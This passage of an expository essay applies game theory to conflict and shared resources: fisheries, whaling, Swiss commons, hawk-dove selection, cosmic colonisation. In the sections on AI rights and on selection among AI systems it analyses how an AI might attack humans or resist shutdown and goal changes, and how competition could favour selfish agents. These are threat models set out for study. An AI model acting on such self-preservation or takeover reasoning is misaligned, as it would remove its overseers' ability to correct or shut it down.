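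Goldstein also asks whether a war would stay limited. He describes a stag hunt in which each side gets 0.4 if both fight a limited war and 0.1 if both fight a total one. If only one side fights a total war, it gets 0.3 and the restrained side gets nothing. With these payoffs, each side should hold back only if it is more than 50 percent sure that the other will. Human enemies have often relied on obvious stopping places, such as a coastline or the line between conventional and nuclear weapons. AI systems may have no cities, civilians or territory, so they would get little in return for following a rule that protected such things.

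He suggests measuring AI capabilities more carefully, capping their growth, and building AI systems that analyse information as people do. He also considers giving AI systems territory or a place in democratic institutions, so that they and humans would have more shared interests to protect.

### Rights as a way to make deals credible

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, look for a legal way to avoid conflict between humans and AI systems. Under present law an AI system is property, so its owner may delete it or change its goals. An AI with goals of its own would have reason to resist, and governments would probably help the owner. Salib and Goldstein describe the result as a prisoner's dilemma in which each side gets 3,000 if neither attacks and 1,000 if both do. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. These are the payoffs of the earlier grabbing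 game multiplied by 1,000.

Threatening an AI with punishment would not help much, because it already expects its owner to shut it down. A right not to be shut down seems more promising. When humans exploit a peaceful AI in one version of the game, this right raises the AI's payoff from 0 to 1,500 and lowers the humans' payoff from 5,000 to 3,500. The AI then prefers obeying to attacking, because attacking would bring it only 1,000.

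But this depends on the exact payoffs. If a lone attacker got 3,999 instead of 5,000, humans would have to give the AI more than 1,000 to stop it from attacking, and would keep less than the 3,000 they could get by leaving it alone. They would then stop exploiting the AI, and the AI would do best to attack them. Humans also give something up as long as they respect the right, so an AI would expect them to abolish it when they had to give up too much.

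Salib and Goldstein therefore propose that AI systems should be able to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. They have ordinary trade in mind, such as computing power in exchange for a new medicine, rather than a contract in which the two sides promise not to destroy each other. No court could enforce that promise, since after a serious breach there might be nobody left to sue. A court can enforce small bargains one at a time, and each bargain leaves both sides a little richer. If trade continues long enough, its total value may exceed anything that either side could gain by attacking.

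A small extension of their game shows how much trade this would take. Suppose an attack ends all trade, and future trade is worth V to each side today. Mutual peace is then worth 3,000 + V to each side. If V is above 2,000, neither side gains by attacking a peaceful partner. But a side that expects an attack still does better by attacking, because it gets 1,000 instead of nothing. This turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. Peace is risk-dominant, meaning it is the better choice for a side that thinks the other is equally likely to attack or not, only if V is above 3,000. Contracts can therefore make peace possible, but they don't guarantee it.

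The proposal also depends on humans having something worth buying. Salib and Goldstein argue that human work could remain useful for longer than many people expect, because an AI gains by concentrating on what it does best and paying people to do the rest. Yudkowsky answers this kind of argument with the example of horses, whose work eventually earned less than their feed cost. If V shrinks as AI systems improve, there is less reason for peace.

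AI systems might not trust the courts either, since humans would run them and could change the law. Salib and Goldstein can reply that humans would gain from these contracts, and so would have less reason to abolish them than to abolish a right that only burdens humans. Even if the contracts worked perfectly, they would not limit how much an AI wants. It could honour every agreement and still end up owning nearly everything, though with much less violence.

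### When both sides would suffer the same disaster

Rivals won't always cooperate, even if their competition could destroy them both. If an agent will suffer that disaster whatever it does, the disaster gives it no reason to hold back.

Suppose two developers can race to build a powerful AI. A lone racer gains 10, two racers can each expect to gain 5, and a developer that stays out gains nothing. If either races, there is a 20 percent chance of a disaster in which each would lose 100. The table shows one developer's expected payoff.

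| | The other stays out | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| **Stay out** | 0 | −20 |
| **Race** | −10 | −15 |

If the other developer races, racing is better by 5. The expected loss of 20 is the same either way, so it doesn't affect the choice. If the disaster caused a loss of 1,000 instead of 100, racing would still be better by 5. So if each developer is sure the other will race, both will race, however bad the disaster would be.

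The developers would behave differently if they thought they might be able to stop the race. If a disaster means a loss of 100, a developer should stay out when it thinks there is more than a one-third chance that the other will stay out too. If the loss is 1,000, a chance of about 3 percent is enough. A developer might also stay out if a second racer would add to the danger. If the loss is 100 and a second racer raises the chance of disaster from 20 percent to 30, joining the race adds 10 to the second developer's expected losses for a gain of 5, so it would stay out. A shared disaster can therefore deter an agent only if the agent thinks its own choice affects the chance of disaster.

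### What verification and enforcement would have to do

What rivals would need to verify depends on the dispute. Rivals who disagree about their strength need only enough information to make the gap between their estimates smaller than their combined losses from a war. In the race, each developer needs evidence that the other is staying out. Between civilizations, proof that nobody was hostile would also remove the need to hide, as Ou shows.

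Inspections also have to be fast. A theft hidden for 30 years delays the victim's response just as distance does, and it uses up nearly half of the 69 years in the earlier example. If the thief could become unbeatable in five years, inspectors would have to find the theft well before then. Inspections can also endanger an honest party. If Japan had let Russian inspectors study its war plans, those plans would have been less likely to work. Useful inspections would therefore have to reveal whether a rival was keeping the deal without revealing how to defeat that rival.

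Enforcement has to make breaking a deal worse than keeping it. In the game of grabbing, an agent gains 2 by grabbing from a rival that holds back, so a fine of more than 2 would deter the agent. If inspectors caught only half of all grabs, the fine would have to be more than 4.

More is needed to prevent war when power shifts. Suppose A and B agree that A will have 0.65 in every round and B 0.35. Today both prefer this to a war, but once A's chance of winning has risen to 0.9, A could expect 0.8 from fighting. To deter A, an enforcer would then have to take more than 0.15 per round from it if it attacked. A cap on A's strength could also remove its reason to attack. If A's chance of winning never rose above 0.75, it could expect no more from fighting than the 0.65 it already had. But A might still frighten B into giving up more, because B could expect only 0.15 from a war. The enforcer would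 therefore have to act against threats as well as attacks.

An enforcer that could do all this would have to be stronger than A, and might be strong enough to take everything for itself. The rivals would then need a reason to trust the enforcer, such as a way to remove it or a share in controlling it.

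## What happens when many users draw on one shared stock?

A shared stock is a resource, such as a fishery, that several users draw on and that regrows according to how much they leave. Rivals can't always divide such a resource by drawing a border, because fish swim across borders and a pasture may be too large to fence. Even peaceful users who know exactly what the others want may still take so much that they ruin the stock and all end up poorer.

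### Hardin's pasture

The biologist Garrett Hardin (1968), in *The Tragedy of the Commons*, imagined a pasture open to all. A herdsman who adds an animal to his herd keeps all the proceeds from selling it, but shares the damage from overgrazing with every other herdsman. So he adds one animal, then another, and the other herdsmen do the same. Hardin concluded that this leads them all to ruin.

Suppose ten herdsmen share the pasture. One more cow is worth 1 to its owner, but the extra grazing causes a total loss of 2, shared equally among the ten. The owner's share of the loss is only 0.2, so he gains 0.8 by adding the cow while the group loses 1. If all ten add a cow, each gains 1 and loses 2. This is the prisoner's dilemma again, with ten players instead of two.

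Hardin's main subject was population growth, but he also blamed the "freedom of the seas" for bringing fish and whales closer to extinction. He thought private property could save resources that people can fence, but that air and water needed coercive laws or taxes. He also noted that an open pasture may work for centuries while war, poaching and disease keep the herds small. In a later article, Econlib's *The Tragedy of the Commons*, he wrote that an "unmanaged commons" ends in ruin, which leaves open the possibility that a managed one may not.

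Hardin's herdsman thinks about one animal at a time and never about next year's grass. A herdsman who looked ahead would have a selfish reason to leave some grass, so it isn't obvious that the pasture must be ruined.

### The fish war

In *The Great Fish War*, Levhari and Mirman (1980) studied users who do look ahead. They had in mind two countries fishing the same waters, at a time when countries often clashed over fishing rights. *Fish Wars* extends their model to any number of countries.

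If the users leave an amount y in the water, the next round's stock is y raised to the power α, where α is between 0 and 1. The units are chosen so that an unfished stock settles at 1. Each user's payoff in a round is the logarithm of its catch, so doubling the catch always adds the same amount to the payoff. Users discount later rounds by δ.

Let x be the stock at the start of a round, and suppose that each of the other N − 1 users takes a fraction λ of it. A user who takes c then leaves

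y = x − (N − 1)λx − c.

If everyone takes a fixed fraction, a stock that is 1 percent larger now means catches that are about 1 percent larger in this round, α percent larger in the next, α² percent larger in the one after, and so on. With discounting, these gains add up to 1 + αδ + (αδ)² + …, or 1/(1 − αδ). The user therefore chooses c to maximize

ln c + [αδ/(1 − αδ)] ln y,

and the best choice satisfies

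y = [αδ/(1 − αδ)] c.

With α = 0.5 and δ = 0.95, each user wants the remaining stock to equal about 0.9 times its own catch. A sole user therefore leaves about 0.9 times the whole catch, while ten equal users leave only about 0.9 times what one of them takes, because each weighs the remaining stock against its own catch alone.

Since the users are alike, c is λx and y is (1 − Nλ)x. Solving for λ shows that together they leave the fraction

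αδ/(N − (N − 1)αδ).

For two users, this matches Amir and Nannerup's derivation in *Information Structure and the Tragedy of the Commons in Resource Extraction* (2000). The table shows where the stock settles when α = 0.5 and δ = 0.95.

| Users | Each takes | Together they leave | Long-run stock | Total catch per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **One user, or joint management** | 52% in total | 48% | 0.475 | 0.249 |
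| **Two rivals** | 34% | 31% | 0.31 | 0.214 |
| **Ten rivals** | 9% | 8% | 0.08 | 0.076 |
| **A hundred rivals** | 1% | 1% | 0.009 | 0.009 |

The total catch ends up 14 percent smaller than under joint management when two rivals share the stock, and about 70 percent smaller when ten do. Each of the ten takes a much smaller fraction of the stock than either of the two does, so a user could look modest while contributing to severe overuse.

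The damage takes time to show. If ten rivals start on an unfished stock, they catch 0.92 in the first round, while joint managers would catch 0.53. The rivals' total catch stays ahead for three rounds and falls behind in the fourth.

In this model, competition causes overuse, and more competitors cause more of it, but they never exhaust the stock. By the strict definition they aren't resource hogs either, since each leaves some fish for its own later use. But this depends on two generous assumptions. The first is logarithmic utility, which makes a catch of zero infinitely bad, so nobody ever takes the last fish. The second is that a small stock regrows very fast. With α = 0.5, a remnant of 0.01 grows tenfold in one round, and a remnant of 0.0001 grows a hundredfold.

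### Why overuse is not the only possible result

Overuse in the fish war occurs because each user takes a fixed share of whatever stock it finds. If user A leaves an extra fish, user B takes part of the benefit. Amir and Nannerup show that this overuse disappears if both users commit at the start to a complete schedule of catches. B's later catches then don't depend on what A leaves, so A gets the whole benefit, and both users catch what joint managers would.

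One proposal is for a regulator to ask fishers to submit binding catch plans. No fisher could gain by departing alone from such a plan, so the regulator would have less to police than under ordinary quotas. But this result requires that the stock not change unpredictably and that fishers' catches not affect one another's prices. Someone must also be able to hold the fishers to their plans.

The threat of retaliation can deter grabbing in the repeated game, and it can also protect a fishery. In a 1987 paper that Amir and Nannerup discuss, Cave modeled two users who agree on smaller catches and return to the fish war if either cheats. With the numbers above, that threat is strong enough to keep both at the joint optimum. But in *Fishing as a Supergame*, Hannesson (1997) finds that when fish move around a lot, such agreements hold only among a fairly small number of parties at reasonable discount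 rates.

Users who make no threats and respond only to the current stock may even take too little, as an example in Dutta and Sundaram's *The Tragedy of the Commons?* (1993) shows. Fear could lead users to do this. If everyone expects a rush for the remaining fish once the stock falls below some level, each user has a reason to keep it above that level. Dutta and Sundaram also prove that the users' payoffs always fall short of the best they could reach together, so too much caution is wasteful too.

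*Markov Perfect Nash Equilibria in a Class of Resource Games* proves that a sufficiently productive stock has infinitely many equilibria of this memoryless kind. Some keep the stock close to its efficient level for an arbitrarily long time before overuse sets in. But with enough users, there is also an equilibrium in which everyone takes as fast as possible. Each user's best response to the others is then to do the same, but the users didn't have to end up in that equilibrium.

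### When users exhaust a stock

A stock is much easier to exhaust if it can't regrow faster as it shrinks. Amir and Nannerup consider one that multiplies by the same factor a in every round, whatever its size. After the users have taken their catch, joint managers leave a stock that changes by a factor of aδ per round, and N rivals leave one that changes by

aδ/(N − (N − 1)δ).

(Their paper covers two rivals and mistakenly swaps the factors for the two cases.) With δ = 0.95, the stock changes as follows.

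| Natural growth per round | Joint management | Two rivals | Ten rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| **4%** | −1% | −6% | −32% |
| **8%** | +3% | −2% | −29% |
| **20%** | +14% | +9% | −21% |
| **60%** | +52% | +45% | +5% |

A stock that grows by 8 percent a round survives under joint management but dwindles towards nothing when two rivals draw on it. Ten rivals exhaust any stock that grows by less than about 53 percent a round. The fish war's reassuring result therefore applies only to resources that recover quickly when they are scarce.

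In the top row, the managers run the stock down even when they act as one, because it grows by 4 percent a round and they discount the future by about 5 percent. Competition therefore isn't the cause. The mathematician Colin Clark showed in 1973 that a sole owner may likewise profit from harvesting a stock to extinction if it grows more slowly than money does.

In *The price of whales*, Cherfas describes the choice as whether to "milk or mine" the stock. Suppose one company owns 100,000 whales that can increase by at most 4 percent a year. It can kill at most 4,000 a year without shrinking the herd. If it killed all of them now and invested the proceeds at 6 percent, it would earn the value of 6,000 whales every year, indefinitely. So private property, Hardin's remedy for resources that people can fence, wouldn't save these whales.

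The example assumes that the last whale is as profitable to kill as the first, but a rare animal is usually harder to find. Suppose a whale sells for $10,000, and catching one costs $1,000 when there are 100,000 whales but $10,000 when there are only 10,000. Hunting stops being profitable at 10,000 whales, and if that many can still breed successfully, the species survives. Berck (1979), in *Open Access and Extinction*, argues that the conditions for extinction depend entirely on how the smallest population that can sustain itself compares with the smallest that is worth hunting. Rarity gives less protection if it raises the price, or if hunters looking for a more common species kill the rare one when they meet it.

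The size of the stock at the start can matter too. *The Optimal Extinction of a Renewable Natural Resource* (Cropper, Weinstein and Zeckhauser, 1979) studies a case in which the benefit from a harvest isn't proportional to its size. In that case, if the interest rate exceeds the species' potential growth, extinction is the most profitable course only when the stock is already small. So competitors could reduce a stock so far that even a sole owner would profit most by harvesting the rest.

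### Whaling

Industrial whaling had both problems, because many countries could send fleets to the same waters and whales breed slowly. Sports Illustrated's *When a Race Breathes No More* (1970) reported that the Antarctic catch of fin whales had fallen from more than 30,000 a year in the early 1960s to about 2,500 less than a decade later. Blue whales were so scarce that deaths from natural causes and "accidental" harpooning might have outnumbered births. The bowhead and two species of right whale had never really recovered from earlier hunting.

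Either competition or slow growth could have produced these figures, so they don't show which did more of the damage. But a sole owner wouldn't always have killed every whale, and competition is the greater danger to a population that an owner would profit most by keeping. In one set of calculations, with a high price relative to costs, *Economics and the Resumption of Commercial Whaling* finds that the most profitable policy would keep 51,000 to 59,000 whales and kill 1,600 to 1,750 a year, about 3 percent of the stock.

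The whaling countries eventually held back. *Whales and Whaling* (Fitter, 1975) described the industry and the whales as heading for "mutual extinction", and reported that the Soviet Union would send two Antarctic expeditions the next season instead of three. In 1982 the International Whaling Commission, through which the whaling countries set quotas, voted for a moratorium on commercial whaling, which began in the 1985–86 season. A few countries kept hunting under objections or exemptions.

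By then the industry had much less to lose than in 1960, so the moratorium is weak evidence that competitors will give up a resource while it is still plentiful. But it did prevent a return to full-scale hunting as populations recovered. At least some species could recover, since the California gray whale had already partly recovered after decades of complete protection.

### Pastures with rules

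Villagers in Törbel, in southern Switzerland, have shared their summer pastures for centuries without ruining them. According to Swissinfo, an agreement has regulated the village's common meadows, forests and water channels since 1483. The rules kept outsiders' animals off the pastures, limited how many animals each villager could graze there, and required villagers to help with maintenance every year.

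The anthropologist Robert Netting studied the village of Törbel in *Balancing on an Alp* (1981). *Commons and peasant studies* calls the book a cornerstone of the work of the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who used Törbel as a leading case in *Governing the Commons* (1990). A villager could send only as many cows to the summer pasture as he could feed through the winter. This rule was hard to cheat because winter hay was limited and neighbours could easily count the cows in a barn. The official who enforced it could fine offenders and keep half the money, which gave him a reason to look for them. The more offenders he caught, the smaller the fine could be and still deter people.

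Keeping outsiders away is just as important, because restraint is worthwhile only if those who practise it can keep enough of the resulting gain. Suppose ten users of an open fishery agreed to catch less and the fish recovered. Fishing there would become more profitable, and newcomers would arrive and benefit from the original ten's sacrifice.

Ostrom used Törbel and many other cases to derive eight design principles for lasting commons. The resource and the group have clear boundaries. The rules suit local conditions, and most of the people who live under them can help to change them. Monitors who answer to the users watch both them and the resource. Penalties start small and grow with repeated offences. Users can settle disputes at little expense, and outside authorities accept their right to organize. Where the resource is part of a larger system, several layers of organization share the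 work of managing it.

These arrangements don't fit neatly into Hardin's choice between private property and coercive law. House of Switzerland's *The Swiss village that changed ecology* explains that a commons of this kind needs neither individual ownership nor a government to oversee it. Törbel is not the only Swiss example, since Tobias Haller and his colleagues find that Swiss commoners' organizations have managed alpine pastures and forests for several centuries.

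But the villagers of Törbel lived in conditions very different from Hobbes's state of nature. They saw one another every day, expected their grandchildren to use the same pasture, and could keep strangers out because the wider society respected their claim to it. The rules also limited each villager's use of the pasture but not how rich he could become elsewhere.

### Talking and fining in the laboratory

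A village that has lasted for five centuries differs from other places in many ways, so it is hard to tell which rule kept the pasture healthy. Experiments can change one condition at a time. In *Covenants with and without a Sword* (1992), Ostrom, Walker and Gardner tested the common assumption that when people are strongly tempted to break their promises, those promises are credible only if an outside authority enforces them. The title refers to Hobbes's view that covenants without a sword behind them are only words.

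Groups of eight people repeatedly divided tokens between a safe investment and a shared one. The shared investment's return per token started high but fell as the group put more into it. In some sessions, players could talk before deciding, and in others they could pay a fee to fine another player. The table gives rounded results for players with many tokens, as a share of the largest possible gain from the shared investment.

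| What players could do | Share of the maximum gain |
|---|---|
| Neither talk nor fine | About 20% |
| Talk once | About 55% |
| Talk repeatedly | About 75% |
| Fine, but not talk | About 35%, or 10% after subtracting fees and fines |
| Talk once, then choose to have fines | About 90%, even after subtracting fees and fines |

Talking helped a great deal, even though the players didn't have to keep their word. Without talk, fines left groups worse off than having no fines, because players spent so much on punishing one another. Fines worked best in groups that had discussed a plan and chosen to enforce it, and those groups needed few of them. Hobbes was therefore partly right, since promises held better when backed by some means of punishment, but the players could do the punishing themselves.

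The groups that chose to have fines may also have been more cooperative from the start, so the last row doesn't measure the effect of fines alone. The experiments were easier than a real fishery in other ways too. The shared investment was fully restored every round, however badly the group had overused it. Everyone could see the total amount invested, nobody new could join, and no player could become strong enough to ignore a fine.

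### The commons that failed

The field evidence could also make long-lived commons seem more typical than they were, because successful commons may be easier to find. A village that has managed a pasture for 500 years leaves records and attracts researchers, while one that ruined its pasture in the fifteenth century may have left no trace.

The same problem affects the design principles. Suppose nine in ten surviving commons had someone monitoring the users. This would be strong evidence for monitoring if only two in ten failed commons did, but no evidence if nine in ten did. Ostrom's book includes failed and fragile cases, so her comparison is more useful than a list of successes, though she couldn't draw a random sample of every commons that ever existed.

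This criticism limits what Törbel can show about how often people hold back, but Törbel is still a counterexample to the claim that users of a shared stock must ruin it. It is harder to say how many other resources could have similar rules. The villagers could count cows and turn away a stranger's herd, but for most of the whaling era no one could keep a new fleet off the high seas.

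## Does selection favour those who take the most?

Rules can protect a shared stock only if its users can agree on and enforce them. Where they can't, the mix of users may change through selection, in which the traits of agents that survive, spread or copy themselves faster become more common. Selection requires no foresight, so it works on viruses as well as companies.

If taking more resources makes a colony multiply faster, selection could fill a population with greedy colonies even if they were very rare at first. Suppose one colony in a million is greedy, and greedy colonies multiply 2 percent faster per generation than the others. After about 700 generations, half of all colonies will be greedy. But in biology, greed often doesn't speed up reproduction.

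### Hawks and doves

Animals of the same species often settle disputes by roaring, pushing or displaying, even when they have weapons that could kill. In 1973 John Maynard Smith and George Price showed how selection could produce this restraint without acting for the good of the species. Biologists usually explain their idea with a simple model, the hawk-dove game.

Suppose two equally strong animals compete for a prize. A hawk fights until it wins or is injured. A dove only displays, and it retreats if the other animal attacks. Winning the prize adds 4 offspring, and an injury subtracts 10. When two hawks meet, each has an even chance of winning or being injured, so each can expect (4 − 10)/2, or −3. When two doves meet, each gets the prize half the time. The table shows the expected change in offspring for the animal on the left.

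| | Meets a hawk | Meets a dove |
|---|---|---|
| **Hawk** | −3 | 4 |
| **Dove** | 0 | 2 |

If a fraction h of the population are hawks, a hawk's expected payoff is 4(1 − h) − 3h = 4 − 7h, and a dove's is 2(1 − h) = 2 − 2h. These are equal when h is 0.4. When fewer than 40 percent are hawks, hawks do better and become more common. Above 40 percent, hawks injure one another so often that doves do better. So the population settles at 40 percent hawks. In general, the fraction of hawks settles at the value of the prize divided by the loss from an injury.

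If the prize is worth more than a hawk loses by being injured, everyone ends up a hawk. With a prize of 12, a hawk that meets another hawk gets 1 on average, while a dove that meets a hawk runs away and gets nothing.

The doves in this game hold back only because fighting is dangerous. Selection also doesn't produce the best result for the population, since each animal gets 1.2 on average at the stable mix but would get 2 if all were doves.

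Animals that fight back can make peace more stable. A retaliator acts like a dove unless its opponent attacks, and then it fights like a hawk. In a population of retaliators, each retaliator gets 2 and a lone hawk gets −3, so hawks can't spread. But doves do just as well as retaliators while there are no hawks, so their share of the population may drift upwards. If it rose above about 71 percent, hawks could invade.

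The result also depends on weapons, as Ou's threshold for striking does. An animal that could kill its rivals without risking injury would have no reason to be a dove.

### Viruses that kill slowly

A hawk risks its own injury, but a greedy consumer may mostly harm others. In 2006 the biologist Benjamin Kerr and colleagues tested whether restraint could survive in that case. They used T4, a virus that infects the bacterium *E. coli*, copies itself inside the cell and then bursts it. "Rapacious" viruses enter and leave their hosts quickly, so they outcompete slower, "prudent" ones that share the same bacteria. But they also wipe out the bacteria sooner and produce fewer viruses overall.

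Kerr and colleagues kept bacteria and viruses in a large array of small wells and regularly moved some between wells. In some arrays, migrants came only from neighbouring wells, while in others they could come from any well. Prudent viruses dominated when migration was local, and rapacious ones took over when it was unrestricted.

When viruses could migrate only to nearby wells, rapacious ones ran out of bacteria to infect once they had killed those in their own well and the wells around it. When they could migrate anywhere in the array, they kept reaching wells that were still full of bacteria.

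A follow-up from the same group, *Unrestricted migration favours virulent pathogens in experimental metapopulations*, traced rapacity to mutations at a single place in the virus's genes. These mutations were enough to explain why the better competitors were less productive. The virus can therefore easily lose its restraint, which lasts only while local conditions keep removing the mutants.

Restraint can also survive because taking more helps an enemy. In *Evolution of Restraint in a Structured Rock-Paper-Scissors Community*, Nahum, Harding and Kerr (2011) studied three kinds of bacteria, each of which beats one of the others and loses to the third. If "rock" grows faster, it destroys more "scissors", which had been holding back "paper". Paper beats rock, so faster growth can leave rock worse off. Nahum and colleagues found that slower growth could evolve when the bacteria didn't spread far.

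### Wasteful and efficient yeast

Yeast can ferment glucose quickly but get little energy from each molecule, or respire it more slowly and get several times as much. *The tragedy of the commons in microbial populations*, a review of experiments on microbes, explains that the whole population does best if every cell uses glucose efficiently, but each cell multiplies fastest by consuming it as quickly as possible.

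MacLean and Gudelj (2006), in *Resource competition and social conflict in experimental populations of yeast*, grew together two strains that were genetically alike except in how they used glucose. One used it quickly and wastefully, the other slowly and efficiently. Depending on how conditions varied over space and time, either one strain eliminated the other or the two coexisted. So the wasteful strain didn't always drive out the efficient one, even though it took glucose that both needed.

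This conflict may be less common outside the laboratory. *Niche-driven evolution of metabolic and life-history strategies in natural and domesticated populations* reports no trade-off between speed and efficiency across diverse yeast strains grown with plenty of glucose. Fast yeasts and efficient yeasts also seem to live mostly in different places, so they rarely compete.

In another yeast experiment, some strains (the producers) made an enzyme, invertase, that breaks table sugar into simpler sugars outside the cell. Other strains (the cheats) didn't make it and ate the sugars their neighbours had broken down. MacLean, Fuentes-Hernandez and colleagues (2010), in *A Mixture of “Cheats” and “Co-Operators” Can Enable Maximal Group Benefit*, first checked that this was a real conflict. The cheats had a 4 percent advantage when there was no table sugar to break down, but the producers grew about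 20 percent faster when each strain grew alone on table sugar.

When the two strains grew together, the rarer one had the advantage, much as in the hawk-dove game. Their proportions were stable at about 38 percent producers if the cells were well mixed and 46 percent if they were more clustered. Producers survived partly because the enzyme stays near the cell that makes it, so they get more than an equal share of the sugar it releases. Clustering gave them a little extra help because more of that sugar then went to other producers.

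But the population grew largest when it included some cheats. Yeast cells waste glucose when there is a lot of it, and producers don't adjust their output to how much table sugar is left. A population of only producers therefore released glucose faster than it could use it efficiently. An agent that contributes nothing may still benefit the group, although selection doesn't maintain the mix that would produce the most yeast.

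### Who pays for greed

Restraint can survive selection when enough of the damage from taking too much falls on the individuals responsible or their kin. In the hawk-dove game, for example, a hawk that fights over a resource risks injury itself, while a virus that uses up its local hosts leaves its descendants with none if they can't spread elsewhere.

This condition can be written as a simple inequality. Suppose greed brings an individual g extra offspring, and the damage it does costs the whole population D offspring. If a fraction f of those losses falls on the individual's own descendants and close relatives, selection favours restraint when

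fD > g.

If taking more brings a gain of 1 and causes total losses of 4, selection favours restraint when more than a quarter of the losses fall on the taker's family. In a large, well-mixed population, that fraction, f, is close to zero, so selection favours greed even if it does enormous damage. This is the evolutionary counterpart of Hardin's pasture, where a herdsman bears only a tenth of the loss that his extra cow causes.

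The condition is hard to meet where there is plenty of unclaimed territory, because a lineage has to live with the damage it does only when it can no longer move on. *Spatial Structure, Transmission Modes and the Evolution of Viral Exploitation Strategies* describes experiments with another virus that infects bacteria. Early in an epidemic, when uninfected hosts were abundant, selection favoured the more virulent strain. As uninfected hosts became rarer, it favoured viruses that lay dormant in their hosts.

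### The race for empty space

In *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson tried to predict how interstellar colonists would behave without knowing what they would want. If nothing travels faster than light, the colonists at the edge of an expanding civilization will be descendants of whoever moved outward fastest. Colonists who stopped to enjoy what they had found would fall behind, so those best at spreading would eventually hold the frontier, whatever most of the original civilization wanted.

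Haste could give colonists a large advantage. Suppose habitable systems are 10 light-years apart and ships travel at a tenth of the speed of light, so each journey takes 100 years. Careful colonists spend another 100 years in each system before launching new ships. Hasty colonists strip what they need in 10 years and move on. The careful group advances 50 light-years every thousand years, and the hasty group advances about 91. If neither group blocked the other, the hasty one would soon hold about six times the volume.

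Selection at such a frontier rewards speed. Hasty colonists should leave behind anything that takes too long to extract, and Hanson's model predicts large quiet regions with vast unused resources. Even here, a colonist that stayed until it had taken every last bit of matter would fall behind. Slower colonists might later use what the first wave left, unless that wave had ruined it.

Taking the most might not be the quickest way to spread. A parasite that cripples its host can't travel far on it, and colonists who ruined a star system before their ships were ready would be stranded. Hanson's argument is strongest if using resources wastefully gets ships launched sooner, which depends on technology that nobody has.

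### Selection among AI systems

The AI researcher Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that selection could also shape AI systems. Selection requires only that systems vary, that new ones inherit features from old ones, and that some kinds spread more than others. Companies already build different systems and copy the ones that do well. Biological evolution is slow because it takes many generations, but AI systems might one day redesign themselves many times an hour.

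Hendrycks expects competition among companies and armies to favour AI systems that behave selfishly. For example, one company might tell its AI agent never to break the law, while another tells its agent only to avoid getting caught. The second agent may rarely break the law, but it has more options, so it will sometimes succeed where the first fails. The first company might then lose business to the second. Nobody has to intend this result. In Hendrycks's sense, an AI behaves selfishly if it spreads at the expense of others, whether or not it has selfish feelings.

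His argument shows which traits selection might favour, but not how strongly. People also choose which systems to keep, as breeders do with dogs, and breeders have produced many gentle dogs. If courts fined companies heavily for their agents' crimes, law-abiding agents would be the better investment. The fines would make greed hurt the greedy, as local migration does for viruses. Hendrycks proposes constraints on AI agents, careful design of their motives, and institutions that reward cooperation. He worries that competition will weaken such measures, and that people will have less say in which systems are kept as AI systems take over more decisions.

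### Futures that nobody chose

In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi calls the result of such a process an "evolutionary future". Competition produces this future, and almost nobody would have chosen it, though it need not be bad.

Assadi's main historical example is farming. Early farmers had worse nutrition and more disease than hunter-gatherers, so most people probably wouldn't have chosen farming for the whole world. But farmland fed more people per acre, and larger groups tended to win fights over land. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers had to move away, take up farming or die. Each group that took up farming may have acted sensibly, given what its neighbours were doing.

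Modern societies seem to escape this pressure. Many countries, for example, have survived despite restricting nuclear power more tightly than fossil fuels, which Assadi considers a competitive disadvantage. He suggests this freedom may be temporary. Most people now have more than they need to survive, so they can make choices that don't help them compete. Technology also changes so fast that selection has little time to favour the institutions best suited to any one stage of it. If growth reached its limits and technology stopped changing, both protections would disappear.

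Assadi describes three ways to avoid an evolutionary future:

- A world government could ban practices that are advantageous but unwanted.
- Separate powers could agree not to use them and enforce the agreement.
- Defence could become so much easier than attack that each group could safely ignore its competitors.

The sea once gave some hunter-gatherers the third kind of protection. On remote islands, such as the Andamans in the Indian Ocean, they could keep their way of life because farmers had no ships that could reach them.

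Assadi finds it hard to see how people could avoid an evolutionary future unless at least one of these conditions holds. If that is right, the probability of such a future is at least the probability that all three fail. Someone who gives each condition a 50 percent chance of holding, assuming that the earlier ones have failed, must then put the probability of an evolutionary future at 12.5 percent or more. To put it below 0.1 percent, someone who gives all three the same chance would need to be more than 90 percent confident in each.

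Advanced AI could make any of the three more likely. Human values change partly because people die and their successors disagree with them. An AI system would not have to age, could check its copies for errors, and could return to an earlier version if its goals drifted. Rivals might also build machines together to enforce a treaty, if each could trust the other's engineering. Entrants in a 2015 programming contest wrote software that looked honest but cheated in a pretend disarmament inspection. The winning program could wrongly identify an object with very little fissile material as a nuclear warhead, so a country could have received credit for dismantling weapons it still had.

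### Can patient agents copy the winners?

In his 2025 talk *Can Goodness Compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith takes up the same problem and separates two dangers that people often confuse. The first is a wasteful race, which all sides would prefer to slow down together, so a binding agreement could help them all. The second, more serious danger is that agents with some values will outcompete agents with others, even if nobody wastes anything. An agreement may not help then, because the winners have no reason to want one.

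The main reply to this second danger is that agents with good values can do whatever their rivals do. Paul Christiano called this the "strategy-stealing assumption". For example, someone who wants to make people happy might compete with an AI that wants to make paperclips. Both can gather resources, defend themselves and expand in the same way. They need to differ only at the end, when each uses its resources for its own goal.

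This strategy requires patience. If an agent can grow by 2 percent a year but spends half of each year's growth on what it values, it grows by only 1 percent. After 500 years, a rival that started at the same size and spent nothing would be about 140 times as large. An agent that postponed all its spending would match the rival, so caring about something other than growth is no handicap to an agent that can wait.

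An agent that waits will find it hard to know when to stop, because the first to start spending falls behind unless it is safe from the others by then. Assadi mentions that the race might end in tens of billions of years, when the expansion of the universe will have separated groups of galaxies so completely that nothing can travel between them. If each generation rewards its members for gathering resources, they may also come to value the gathering for its own sake while they wait. Carlsmith describes a general pressure in this direction, since an agent that wants power as an end is not tempted to spend it on anything else.

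Carlsmith's hardest case is a value system he compares to locusts, which want only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. They might burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1 percent faster. An agent that wanted to use galaxies for something couldn't copy that, because it would reach every galaxy first but have nothing left to use. Even the paperclip maker would rather agree to a slower race, but the locusts would refuse because they want to burn galaxies.

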